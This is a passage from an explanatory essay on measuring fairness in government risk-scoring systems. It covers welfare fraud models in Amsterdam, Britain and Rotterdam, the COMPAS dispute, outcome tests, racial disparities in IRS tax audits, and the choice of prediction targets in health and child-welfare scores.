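So far this section has treated the base rates as accurate. In Amsterdam they are the share of test cases that officials judged to warrant investigation, and the city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. The labelled cases were also not typical of beneficiaries. More than half of the model's training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while the city's caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population.

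The gap between 47% and 60% would disappear if about one in five of the non-Dutch "true cases" were mislabelled and the other labels were correct. The theorems would then no longer make the fairness measures conflict, and any mislabelled people whom the model had flagged would count as false positives instead of true positives. The published rates don't show whether this happened. An agency that blames a disparity on base rates is therefore relying on its own past decisions, and should show why they can be trusted.

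Adjusting the data until the base rates match can still leave a disparity. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites work by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data in this way. The usual measures then appeared to show parity, but the researchers still found an absolute disparity of about 10% when they used data from audit studies. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility* suggests addressing the social causes of the difference in base rates instead. The agency may be able to address some of those causes itself. If self-employed people make more mistakes because their form is harder, a simpler form would reduce both the mistakes and the conflict between measures.

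### The COMPAS dispute

The theorems grew out of an argument about COMPAS, a commercial score used in American courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. As Chouldechova recounts, the newsroom ProPublica found in 2016 that among defendants who didn't reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that high-risk ratings were correct about equally often for both groups, and other researchers showed that the scores were well calibrated.

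In the data from Broward County, Florida, the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If precision and false negative rates were equal for both groups, this difference alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. Both sides' figures were correct, and only a near-perfect score could have satisfied them both. The labels were a problem here too, because the records show only who was caught. In the latest statistics available to Chouldechova, American police had solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes.

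### The case for equal error rates

Since an agency usually can't equalise every measure, it has to decide which matters most. Equal false positive rates are an appealing choice for a fraud check because, if the state asked only for a correct application, two people who submitted one should face the same risk of investigation. Kleinberg and colleagues write that members of the higher-scoring group "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores".

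Chouldechova's paper also connects false positive rates to harm. If every flag brings the same penalty, then among people who did nothing wrong, the difference between two groups' average penalties equals the penalty times the gap in their false positive rates. For example, if an investigation delays payment by 30 days, then at the Amsterdam test rates, non-Dutch applicants who warranted no investigation would wait 5.4 days longer on average than Dutch applicants in the same position, a difference that precision does not measure.

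The argument for equal error rates rests on the moral assumption that everyone with the same true label is equally deserving, as *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) explains. That seems reasonable for people whose applications were correct, but much less so for people whose applications were incorrect, because that label covers both forging a payslip and misreading a question. The case for equal false positive rates is therefore stronger than the case for equal false negative rates, at least in a fraud check.

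The choice of fairness measure also depends on what the score is used for. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal false negative rates may suit a screening test that only triggers a second look, while equal false positive rates suit a decision to detain someone. The reasoning about detention seems to fit a benefit check better when the second look delays someone's rent money, even though the check resembles a screening test.

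A weaker position is that unequal errors are a warning sign. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman looks at the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate, because a system that errs towards flagging people in one group and towards clearing people in another may be unfair. In the Amsterdam test, the false positive rate for Dutch applicants was less than half their false negative rate, while for non-Dutch applicants it was slightly higher than their false negative rate.

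### Hedden's coins

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that only one of eleven proposed criteria, calibration, could be a requirement of fairness. He describes a clearly fair prediction and checks which criteria it violates.

Everyone gets a coin at random, with a label giving its true chance of landing heads, and then goes to a random room. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The obvious method is to read the label, use it as the score and predict heads if it is above 0.5. Room A has twelve people with coins labelled 0.75 and eight with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has ten with 0.6 and ten with 0.4. If the coins land exactly as often as their labels suggest, the results are:

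| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| **Base rate (heads)** | 50% | 50% |
| **Predicted heads** | 60% | 50% |
| **False positive rate** | 30% | 40% |
| **False negative rate** | 10% | 40% |
| **Precision** | 75% | 60% |

The base rates are equal and the method ignores which room a person is in, yet its predictions violate every criterion except calibration. This happens because Room B has more people whose coins are hard to predict. Hedden concludes that unequal error rates don't make a prediction unfair, though he accepts that they can be evidence of unfairness. He also distinguishes the prediction from its use. An accurate score can contribute to an unjust decision, and the remedy may then be to change the decision or society.

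*People are not coins* (2022) argues in response that coins are the wrong model, because most machine learning predicts what one person will do from data about others, while a coin's label describes only that coin. According to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, this leaves open whether the other criteria are necessary for such systems.

Hedden has a partial answer, because his argument also covers any calibrated prediction of human behaviour, as long as people are assigned to rooms at random. But if thousands of people were assigned this way, both rooms would get almost the same mix of people and have almost equal error rates. A large gap in error rates between two big groups means that membership is connected to the inputs, the outcomes or the errors in the scores, and Hedden concedes that race and gender, unlike rooms, shape people's lives. His example shows that unequal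 error rates are not always unfair, but it gives an agency no reason to ignore them, especially when its scores are estimates from old labels and nobody knows a claimant's true chance of a mistake, as they do with the coins in his example.

### One threshold for everyone

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) defend a different standard, in which an agency estimates each person's risk as accurately as possible and applies one threshold to everybody. If catching a mistake is worth four times what a check costs, the agency should check everyone whose risk is above 25%, whatever their group. Error rates will then differ between groups whose members' risks are spread differently, but Corbett-Davies and Goel do not consider this difference wrong.

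The paper uses the Broward County data to show the harm that equalising false positive rates could do. If the threshold for detention starts at a 25% risk, the least harmful way to equalise the rates is to raise it to about 31% for black defendants and lower it to about 17% for white defendants. (The paper prints these two figures the other way round, but its explanation only works in this order.) A white defendant with a 20% risk would then be jailed, while a black defendant with a 30% risk would be released. If the victims mostly come from the defendant's own community, black residents would bear the harm from the more lenient threshold.

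They add that a false positive rate can fall for bad reasons. When they averaged the scores of low-risk and high-risk black defendants, the false positive rates became equal only once the scores were barely better than chance. The rate can also fall because of who enters the system. If police start arresting many low-risk people from one group and courts release them all, that group's false positive rate goes down, although its members are worse off.

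They also criticise calibration. A bank that wants to avoid black borrowers could score applicants by neighbourhood alone. If black and white residents of each neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still turn away reliable borrowers because of where they live.

Their argument fits benefit checks less well than it fits courts or lending. It assumes that an error harms everyone equally, but a month without payment is worse for someone with no savings. The claim that equal error rates hurt both groups also assumes that each community shares in the gains from accurate decisions. A fraud check saves public money, while particular claimants go through the needless checks. Corbett-Davies and Goel allow for different thresholds where the harm from errors differs, and they warn that biased labels can corrupt the risk estimates. In an expanded version from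 2023, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues recommend judging a system by its consequences rather than by any formal criterion. They mention a failed Idaho bill that would have required equal error rates in pretrial risk scores.

### Using precision to look for a double standard

If fairness means one threshold for everyone, an auditor needs to check whether a given score corresponds to the same risk in every group. A scoring system can apply a single cut-off and still hold groups to different standards. For example, if a score of 0.25 corresponds to a 15% chance of a mistake among women and a 25% chance among men, an agency that checks everyone with that score is checking women on weaker grounds.

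The economist Gary Becker proposed the *outcome test*, which checks for this by comparing precision between groups. If flags on women are right less often than flags on men, the system may be flagging women too readily. But precision is an average over everyone above the threshold, while the standard concerns the people right at it.

*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example from policing. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%. Searches of white drivers succeed 75% of the time and searches of black drivers 50% of the time. Under the outcome test, this difference indicates discrimination against black drivers, even though the threshold is the same for both groups. The success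 rates differ because they average over everyone searched, including drivers far above the threshold, a problem called *infra-marginality*.

As a partial remedy, Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, compare selection rates as well as precision, and draw a conclusion only if both point the same way. If a group is flagged at a higher rate and its flags are correct less often, it must face a lower threshold, provided that its share of the people at each level of risk only rises or only falls as risk increases. Roughly, this condition means that it should be about as hard to tell risky people from safe ones in either group.

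In the Swedish data, the model flagged women more often than men, and those flags were correct slightly less often than flags on men. The two tests agree, which suggests that the model flagged women on weaker evidence, as long as the small gap in precision wasn't due to chance. The model also flagged people with a foreign background more often, but flags on them were correct more often, so the tests disagree and the combined rule is inconclusive. The same is true for non-Dutch applicants in Amsterdam. An inconclusive result doesn't rule out bias, because a group can face a lower threshold and still have higher precision.

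The tests can give the wrong answer when the condition about risk doesn't hold. Simoiu and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which police search red drivers more often than blue ones (71% against 64%) and find contraband on them less often (39% against 44%). Both tests indicate a lower threshold for red drivers, but the threshold is actually higher for them (30% against 25%). The tests fail because guilt is easier to spot among blue drivers. Gaebler and Goel checked their condition on data about loans, law students, defendants and police stops, and found that it held approximately. They didn't check it on benefit claims. Applications of the rule can also differ from the theorem in other ways. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), a study of peer review, describes its design as only "inspired by" the test, partly because it has to use stand-ins for the quality of a paper.

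An agency that holds its own scores can examine the threshold more directly by comparing how often it finds mistakes among men and women who scored just above the threshold. Outsiders who get only group totals, as the reporters did in Amsterdam, have to rely on the averages.

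## Measuring when outcomes or group membership are unknown

To compare error rates between groups, an auditor needs to know whether each person's application was correct and which group the person belongs to. Agencies usually know whether an application was correct only if they checked it. They often don't know a claimant's ethnicity or religion, because they didn't ask or the claimant declined to answer. If either fact is missing, the auditor may be able to give only a range of possible error rates.

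### Selective labels

Agencies usually check the cases that look most suspicious, so the cases with reliable labels are not typical of the rest. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. If a city's caseworkers always check applicants with new bank accounts and seldom check anyone else, the records will show many more mistakes by people with new accounts, even if both groups make mistakes at the same rate.

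An analyst might fill in the missing labels using checked applicants with the same inputs. This works only if the recorded inputs fully explain who was checked. If caseworkers also chose to check people who sounded evasive on the phone, the checked applicants probably made more mistakes than unchecked applicants with identical records, and the filled-in labels will show too many mistakes.

Without random checks, an auditor can still calculate the lowest and highest possible false positive rates. In the invented city, the model flagged 200 of the 2,000 self-employed applicants, and 80 of the flags were wrong. The auditor doesn't know how many of the other 1,800 applicants made mistakes. If none did, the false positive rate is 80 / 1,880, or 4.3%, and if all did, it is 80 / 80, or 100%.

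The range narrows under the modest assumption that people the model didn't flag make mistakes no more often than people it did. Since 60% of the flagged applications contained a mistake, at most 60% of the other 1,800 do. At least 720 of those are therefore correct, and the false positive rate is at most 80 / 800, or 10%. The same reasoning gives a range of 2.6% to 5% for employees. The two ranges overlap, so this auditor couldn't be sure that the self-employed were worse off, although the true rates were 5% for the self-employed and 2.8% for employees.

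### Britain's model for benefit advances

New claimants of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, can ask for a repayable advance while they wait for their first payment. Since 2021 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a model to score these requests for fraud risk. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, puts the number of people scored at around one million a year. The DWP trained the model on the outcomes of past requests, according to its entry in the public register. It withholds details of how it collected the data, so outsiders can't tell how selectively those requests were labelled.

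In July 2025 the DWP published a fairness assessment covering April 2024 to March 2025. It compares groups on two metrics:

- *Risking disparity* is the ratio between two groups' selection rates. A value of 2 means that the model referred a group to caseworkers at twice the rate of the comparison group.
- *Outcome disparity* is the ratio between two groups' precision. A value of 0.5 means that referrals of a group were correct half as often.

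The department could test only one protected characteristic, age, which it calculates from the date of birth on the claim. For other characteristics, it relies on optional questions that claimants answer when they apply. It analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of claimants answered the question, and too few of the people the model referred had done so. According to Trendall, Amnesty International told a parliamentary committee that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

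The 70% rule addresses a problem, since people who skip the questions may differ from those who answer. But publishing a range could have told readers more than publishing no figure. Suppose 60% of the referred claimants answered and 30% of those said they belonged to an ethnic minority. The share among all referred claimants would then be between 18% and 58%. If 70% had answered, enough to satisfy the rule, the range would still be 21% to 51%.

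To learn more about the model, the department also compared claims by couples and single people, by people who did and didn't report an illness, and by UK and non-UK nationals. It says none of these can stand in for a protected characteristic. But its internal analysis of February 2024 treated disability, marital status and nationality as protected characteristics, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The department's caution about illness and couples is reasonable, because not every illness is a disability and not every couple is married. Its statement that nationality is not a protected characteristic is harder to defend, because section 9 of the Equality Act includes nationality in its definition of race.

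The results were:

| Group | Compared with | Relative referral | Relative correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aged 16–24** | 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| **Aged 25–34** | 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| **Aged 45–54** | 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| **Aged 55–65** | 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| **Aged 66 and over** | 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| **Non-UK nationals** | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| **Couples** | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
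| **Reported an illness** | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the 0.97 for non-UK nationals. The department advises caution about the figures for the oldest group, which made up only 0.1% of the data because people of that age can get Universal Credit only in unusual circumstances.

The department published only these ratios, not the rates behind them. The model can't have referred more than 100% of the oldest group, so the ratio of 49.24 means it referred at most about 2% of claimants aged 35 to 44. The maximum for those aged 55 to 65 is 5.7%.

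### When both ratios point the same way

The DWP considers an outcome "good" when the two ratios are on the same side of 1. It reasons that the model is then referring a group at a rate "consistent with the prevalence of fraudulent Advance requests" in that group. Couples, people who reported an illness, and the two youngest age groups pass this test, but non-UK nationals and people aged 45 and over do not.

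But precision doesn't measure prevalence, because it describes only the requests that the model referred. If 1% of a group's requests are fraudulent, half of the referrals could be correct, or only one in fifty, depending on how well the model distinguishes fraudulent requests from legitimate ones.

The rule also does not account for the size of the ratios. If the model referred a group 1% less often than the comparison group and its referrals of that group were correct 99% less often, the group would pass. If it referred the group 1% more often and those referrals were correct 1% less often, the group would fail.

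The results for couples are a milder version of the first case. The model referred couples only 17% less often than single claimants, but those referrals were correct 76% less often. An outcome test, which compares precision, suggests that the model refers couples on weaker evidence, but the gap could also arise because fraud is easier to spot among single claimants. The combined test by Gaebler and Goel would be inconclusive, since couples were also referred less often. An inconclusive result doesn't show that the outcome is good, because couples may still face a lower threshold.

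Non-UK nationals were more than twice as likely as UK nationals to be referred, which raises a concern under the rule. The outcome test raises no such concern, because referrals of the two groups were correct about as often, so precision gives no sign of a lower threshold for non-UK nationals. The department is still right to look into the difference in referral rates.

The rule works best for older claimants. People aged 55 to 65 were referred 2.8 times as often as the comparison group, and their referrals were correct only slightly more than half as often. Under the combined test, this pattern indicates a lower threshold for older claimants, provided the test's condition about the spread of risk holds. The department acknowledged that for these ages the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect".

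### Wrongful referrals per head

Someone who asked for an advance honestly may care less about precision than about how many needless checks fall on people like them. The ratios can't give the false positive rate, which requires each group's base rate. They can give the ratio between two groups' false positive shares, meaning wrongly referred people as a share of everyone in the group, if the precision *P* for the comparison group is known:

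relative wrongful referral = relative referral × (1 − relative correctness × *P*) / (1 − *P*)

The department doesn't publish *P*, so here are the results for three possible values:

| Group | *P* = 10% | *P* = 30% | *P* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Couples** | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.46 |
| **Non-UK nationals** | 2.28 | 2.30 | 2.34 |
| **Aged 55–65** | 2.93 | 3.30 | 3.98 |
| **Reported an illness** | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.54 |

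When precision for single claimants is above about 21%, couples have more wrongful referrals per head than single claimants, even though the model refers couples less often.

The department's other figures allow a rough guess at the model's precision. The department estimates that fraud and error account for at most £60 million of the £0.8 billion paid in advances, or 7.5%. It also estimates that the model is 2.9 times as good at finding fraud as a random sample. If 7.5% of the requests in a random sample were fraudulent, the model's precision would be about 22%, and couples and single claimants would have about the same number of wrongful referrals per head. This guess could be far off because it treats a share of money as a share of requests.

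Other conclusions hold whatever precision is assumed. Couples face at least four times as many wrongful referrals per correct referral as single claimants. Non-UK nationals face at least 2.27 times as many wrongful referrals per head as UK nationals, and people aged 55 to 65 face at least 2.8 times as many as the comparison group.

### What counts as a correct referral

All of these figures count a referral as correct if a caseworker refused the advance, even if the claimant was honest. Suppose caseworkers refuse 30 of every 100 non-UK nationals referred to them and 31 of every 100 UK nationals, a ratio of 0.97. If five of the 30 were honest people who couldn't prove their identity in time, and none of the 31 were, the true ratio would be 0.81, but the published ratio would still be 0.97.

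Fraudsters also lie about who they are, as the department points out. Someone who uses a pensioner's stolen identity appears in the figures as a pensioner. A high referral rate for a group therefore doesn't show that its real members commit more fraud.

To keep caseworkers' decisions independent of the model, the department withholds the risk rating, doesn't tell them that the model sent the case, and mixes in cases the model rated low-risk. This should limit their tendency to trust the model's judgement. It will work less well if few of their cases are low-risk, because staff who know that nearly all their cases are suspicious can guess the rating. They can also still see facts about the claimant that might prejudice them.

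Claimants have some protection too, because a refusal doesn't end the Universal Credit claim and they can appeal or ask for another advance. The median delay for people who were referred and then approved was one day, while those not referred by any fraud check typically got their money the same day. That is a small harm for most people, but the median doesn't show the longest waits. The department also didn't break the delays down by group or estimate how many refusals were wrong.

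### The random control sample

The department combines the randomly drawn low-risk cases that caseworkers see with an equal number of randomly chosen high-risk cases. It gets its figure of 2.9 by comparing the model's precision with the share of fraud in this combined sample.

A simple average of the two halves couldn't produce that figure. Even if there were no fraud in the low-risk half, the share of fraud in the whole sample would be half the model's precision, and the ratio would be 2. The department must therefore have weighted the cases to reflect how common high and low scores are, or used another method that it doesn't describe.

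With suitable weights, the same sample could correct for selective labels by providing an estimate of the base rate and, if it is large enough, of each group's false positive and false negative rates. The department published none of these estimates. Its top civil servant told Parliament in a letter that it has no "formal random enquiry programme" to measure the exact share of fraudulent requests (Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). The control sample may be too small for that.

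The letter also says that in three years caseworkers had refused around 7,000 requests that the model referred, which saved less than £5 million. The fairness assessment justifies the model partly by the scale of the fraud, and says the model helped to more than halve the problem. Schofield attributes most of the reduction to the department's other controls. A researcher at the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall's sister publication that the small saving raises doubts about whether the model is proportionate. The department did not say whether the model had saved more than it cost.

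### A watchdog's verdict and a new test

On 6 August 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain after Brexit, closed its inquiry into the model without further action. In *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA wrote that it had seen classified information from the department and was assured by it that "nationality, or similar, is not a risk factor in the model". The IMA concluded that EU citizens covered by the withdrawal agreements were at no increased risk of disadvantage.

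But other inputs can act as proxies for nationality, and the model referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals. The public can't tell whether it referred EU citizens less often than other foreigners, because the assessment puts all non-UK nationals in one group.

The department had promised to retrain the model to reduce the inconsistencies for age and nationality, and then to repeat the analysis. Trendall reported in April 2026 that details of the retraining would appear in an "effectiveness assessment" later in the year. On 3 September, the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, published a letter about that assessment dated 10 July, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

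The test that IBTimes UK reported in November 2026 concerns Targeted Case Review, a much larger operation that checks whether people already on Universal Credit get the right amount. Big Brother Watch expects the programme to review more than two million people by the end of the decade. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error*, 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, against an expected 24%. Four out of five reviews therefore found nothing wrong, even though the programme was aimed at claims at risk of being incorrect.

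An assessment of the new model will need a clearer definition of a correct flag. The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that a claim can be at risk because the claimant is being paid too little or too much. If the department counts both as correct flags, the model could have high precision for a group whether reviews mostly raise its payments or mostly cut them.

According to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*, the department admitted to MPs that an early version of the advances model "did not work very well at first" and promised to try later models on small groups before wider use. A small trial makes harm easier to limit but yields fewer cases from each group, so the department may need to check extra cases at random to find out whether the model treats groups differently.

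### Inferring race from names and addresses

When an agency has no record of a person's race, researchers can estimate the probability that the person belongs to a particular racial group. In the United States, they often use Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding, which combines statistics about names with census data about neighbourhoods.

If 40% of Americans with a hypothetical taxpayer's surname are Black, the odds that the taxpayer is Black are 0.4 to 0.6, or 0.67. If the taxpayer's first name is twice as common among Black people as among others, the odds double. If the share of the country's Black population living in the taxpayer's neighbourhood is three times the share of everyone else living there, the odds triple. The combined odds are 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. Multiplying the odds assumes that, within each racial group, people's names are unrelated to where they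 live.

The simplest way to use these probabilities is to treat everyone above 50% as Black. But among people with a probability of 80%, one in five would be in the wrong group. The method also tends to miss Black people who live in mostly white neighbourhoods and have names that are common among white people. They may well be richer than those it identifies. If an agency mostly investigates poor people, the estimated investigation rate for Black people could then be too high.

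### Putting bounds on a disparity

Two other calculations avoid sorting people into groups, and under certain conditions one gives too small a gap and the other too large a gap. Suppose a tax authority audits some of these 2,000 people:

| | 1,000 people with an 80% probability | 1,000 people with a 20% probability |
|---|---|---|
| **Black people audited** | 80 of 800 | 16 of 200 |
| **Others audited** | 12 of 200 | 32 of 800 |
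| **Everyone audited** | 92 of 1,000 | 48 of 1,000 |

The true audit rates are 9.6% for Black people and 4.4% for others, a gap of 5.2 percentage points. A researcher who doesn't know anyone's race sees only the bottom row.

The first calculation counts each person partly in both groups. Someone with an 80% probability of being Black adds 0.8 to the count of Black people and 0.2 to the count of everyone else. This gives audit rates of 8.3% for Black people and 5.7% for others, a gap of 2.6 percentage points. The true gap is larger because the calculation applies the same audit rate to everyone in a column, when Black people were audited at a higher rate than others in the same column.

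The second calculation fits a straight line to the audit rates, which rise from 4.8% to 9.2% as the probability rises from 20% to 80%. Extending the line to 0% and 100% gives rates of 3.3% and 10.7%, a gap of 7.3 points. This gap is too large because people of each race were more likely to be audited in the first column than in the second, and the calculation counts that difference as part of the racial gap.

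The true gap lies between the two results if both of these conditions hold:

- Among people with the same estimated probability, the authority audits Black people at least as often as others.
- Among people of the same race, it audits those with higher estimated probabilities at least as often as those with lower ones.

Researchers can't check these conditions from names and addresses alone. They need to know the actual race of at least some of the people.

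### Racial disparities in American tax audits

Elzayn, Smith, Hertz and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, doesn't ask taxpayers their race or use race to choose whom to audit. The researchers estimated the race of the taxpayers who filed about 148 million returns for 2014, of which the IRS had audited roughly 780,000. To test the two conditions, they matched some returns to voter records from North Carolina, where people state their race when they register.

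They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 times (the weighted calculation) and 4.7 times (the straight line) the rate of others. Even the lower figure is a large disparity, so there is little doubt that a gap exists, although its size is uncertain because no one's race is known for certain. The bounds are reliable only if the conditions that held in the North Carolina data also hold in the rest of the country. The result is also a reason for caution about the British watchdog's reasoning, because it shows how large a gap can arise when the protected characteristic is not an input.

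The gap came mainly from audits of people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for low-income workers. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim it, but the IRS also audited Black claimants much more often than other claimants.

To find out whether this reflected more underpaid tax, the researchers needed outcomes for people the IRS would not normally have audited, which they got from the agency's random audit programme. They trained models on these data to select tax credit claimants for audit in different ways, and compared who each would select.

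When a model aimed to find as much underpaid tax as possible, it didn't select Black claimants at a higher rate than others. Black claimants faced more audits when the researchers gave the model certain other aims or limits:

- It tried to avoid audits that found no error, regardless of how much money was at stake.
- It looked for credits that people had wrongly claimed and ignored other underpaid tax, such as tax on unreported business income.
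- It could choose only a limited share of complicated returns, which take more work to audit.

A model's objective can affect which groups are selected for tax audits. Suppose one tax return has a 90% chance of a $500 error and another has a 40% chance of a $5,000 error. A model designed to find errors as often as possible selects the first, while one designed to recover the most money selects the second, because its expected recovery is $2,000 rather than $450. If the two kinds of return are common in different groups, changing the objective changes which group is audited, even though the tax records and the law stay the same.

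An agency may have practical reasons for its choice. The IRS can check a claimed credit cheaply by post, while auditing a small business takes a trained examiner, so the audits that recover the most tax aren't necessarily the ones that recover the most per dollar spent. But the simulations show that the gap among credit claimants doesn't follow simply from who underpays the most tax, so an agency that blames the gap on taxpayers' behaviour would also have to defend its own priorities.

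In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the Senate that the agency's initial research supported the finding that Black taxpayers may be audited at higher rates. That September he announced that the IRS would substantially reduce the number of postal audits focused on the Earned Income Tax Credit and some similar credits. Because these audits accounted for most of the overall gap, reducing them should narrow it. To narrow the gap among people who claim the credit, the IRS would also have to change how it chooses which of them to audit.

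## Unfairness learned from targets, labels and proxies

In the tax simulations, changing a model's target was enough to change whom it selected. Unfairness can also come from labels, samples and inputs, and most real systems have several of these problems at once.

### A health score that predicted cost

American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and more time with their doctors. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial scores to choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one typical score in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million Americans a year.

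The researchers had a large academic hospital's records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. They also had the score's inputs and target, which companies usually keep secret. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider everyone else in the top 45%.

Although race was not an input, Black patients at the threshold for automatic selection had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. At the same score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia than white patients.

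The cause was the model's target. The programme was meant for people who needed care, but the model predicted how much each patient would cost the following year, as a proxy for need. Sick people usually cost more, but among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients find it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work, even when they have insurance, and that Black patients may trust doctors less or get worse treatment from them. Even an accurate prediction of cost will therefore understate how ill Black patients are.

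The score was well calibrated for cost, its target. In the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An auditor who tested the score only against cost would therefore have found almost nothing wrong. The researchers found the problem only when they compared the scores with illness, which the model didn't predict.

They then simulated a fairer selection by comparing white patients just above the threshold with Black patients just below it, and swapping the two whenever the Black patient was sicker. They repeated this until the patients on either side of the threshold were equally ill. This raised Black patients' share of the automatic places from 17.7% to 46.5%.

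Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, write that replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have produced this increase. That overstates what a new target can do, because the swaps relied on the illnesses patients turned out to have, which no model knows in advance. The researchers also trained three new models on different targets, with more modest results. Each row describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores:

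| Target | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total cost** | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| **Avoidable cost** | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| **Active chronic illnesses** | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Switching the prediction target from total cost to illness nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. The models differ much less in the other columns, so a hospital that compared them only on predictive performance could have chosen the total-cost model without noticing its effect on Black patients.

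The company behind the score repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a target that combined cost with health, keeping the same inputs and training method. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Cost was an understandable choice because saving money was one of the programme's aims, and insurers record costs carefully, while nobody records "need". Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that choosing a target is a policy decision, so an audit should identify who made it and what alternatives they considered. They accept that auditors shouldn't make policy. But auditors can train a model on each plausible target and report whom it would select, as the health researchers did.

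### A child-welfare score that predicted separation

A government in Latin America introduced a score to find children who needed support because their rights were at risk. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that their organisation audited the score in 2019 and 2020, but the institutions that commissioned the audit never released the report. Galdon Clavell and Magaard disclosed the findings in 2026 without naming the country, so outsiders can't check the figures.

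The model used 280 variables from seven official sources, including education and criminal records, to score 3.9 million children. Every month, local offices in pilot areas received a list of children to prioritise, with alerts for those in the top 5% of scores. The model's target was whether a child would enter a protection programme that involved separation from the family. The auditors found that the developers had chosen this target because it was the easiest of several candidates to predict.

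A target can be easy to predict and still be a poor measure of what matters. For example, a model may be trained to predict which children will enter a child protection programme, but many children suffer serious harm without entering one, because no place is free, a judge decides against it or the agency never hears about them. The model therefore learns to find children who resemble the agency's past cases, and can miss the kinds of children the agency has always missed.

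The system's headline accuracy figure was an *area under the ROC curve* of 0.94, meaning that a randomly chosen child who was separated had a 94% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen child who wasn't. The rarity of separation doesn't affect this measure, although Galdon Clavell and Magaard say it inflated the figure. They are right that the measure doesn't show how the model performs at the threshold in use, where it caught 73% of the children who were separated.

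About three in every 1,000 children are separated. The system would flag 50 of those 1,000, and about two of the 50 would be separated. The other 48 may include some who badly need help and some who don't, but the labels don't distinguish between them.

The developers deliberately left indigenous status out of the model, yet indigenous children received higher scores. In the audit, the disparity ratio was 1.0 for indigenous children and 0.78 for other children, so the predicted risk for indigenous children was about 1.3 times as high. Scores also rose as parents' education and municipal income fell, so inputs like these may have acted as proxies for indigenous status. The agency couldn't monitor the gap with the model's own data because the data no longer included indigenous status.

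The audit doesn't show how often Indigenous children's scores were wrong. Even if more of these children were separated from their families, those separations were themselves official decisions.

Foreign children had the opposite problem. The model predicted high risk for children with national citizenship at 1.62 times the rate for foreign children. Many migrant children have no national identification number, so official records probably contain less information about them, and a low score could simply reflect that missing information.

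The inputs also reflected an assumption about parents, with 40 variables describing mothers and only 15 describing fathers. The system scored 16- and 17-year-olds even though the developers had excluded them from training and testing.

### Rotterdam's labels and sample

Rotterdam trained its welfare fraud model on the results of earlier investigations. Between 2017 and 2021, the city used the model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients and selected those with the highest scores for investigation, about 1,000 people on average. Some had to send in documents, while others had home visits in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes.

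The city gave reporters the model itself, which agencies almost never do. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, explain that the model has 500 *decision trees*. Each tree is a series of up to nine questions about a person, such as whether they are female, and the answers lead to a number. The training program builds each tree to correct the errors of earlier ones, and the numbers from all the trees together produce the score.

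The training data covered 12,707 past investigations, according to an article published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The city had chosen some people for investigation at random, and others because of anonymous tips or in campaigns aimed at a particular group, such as young men in one neighbourhood. About half of the training cases had a fraud label, compared with 21% of people in a random sample.

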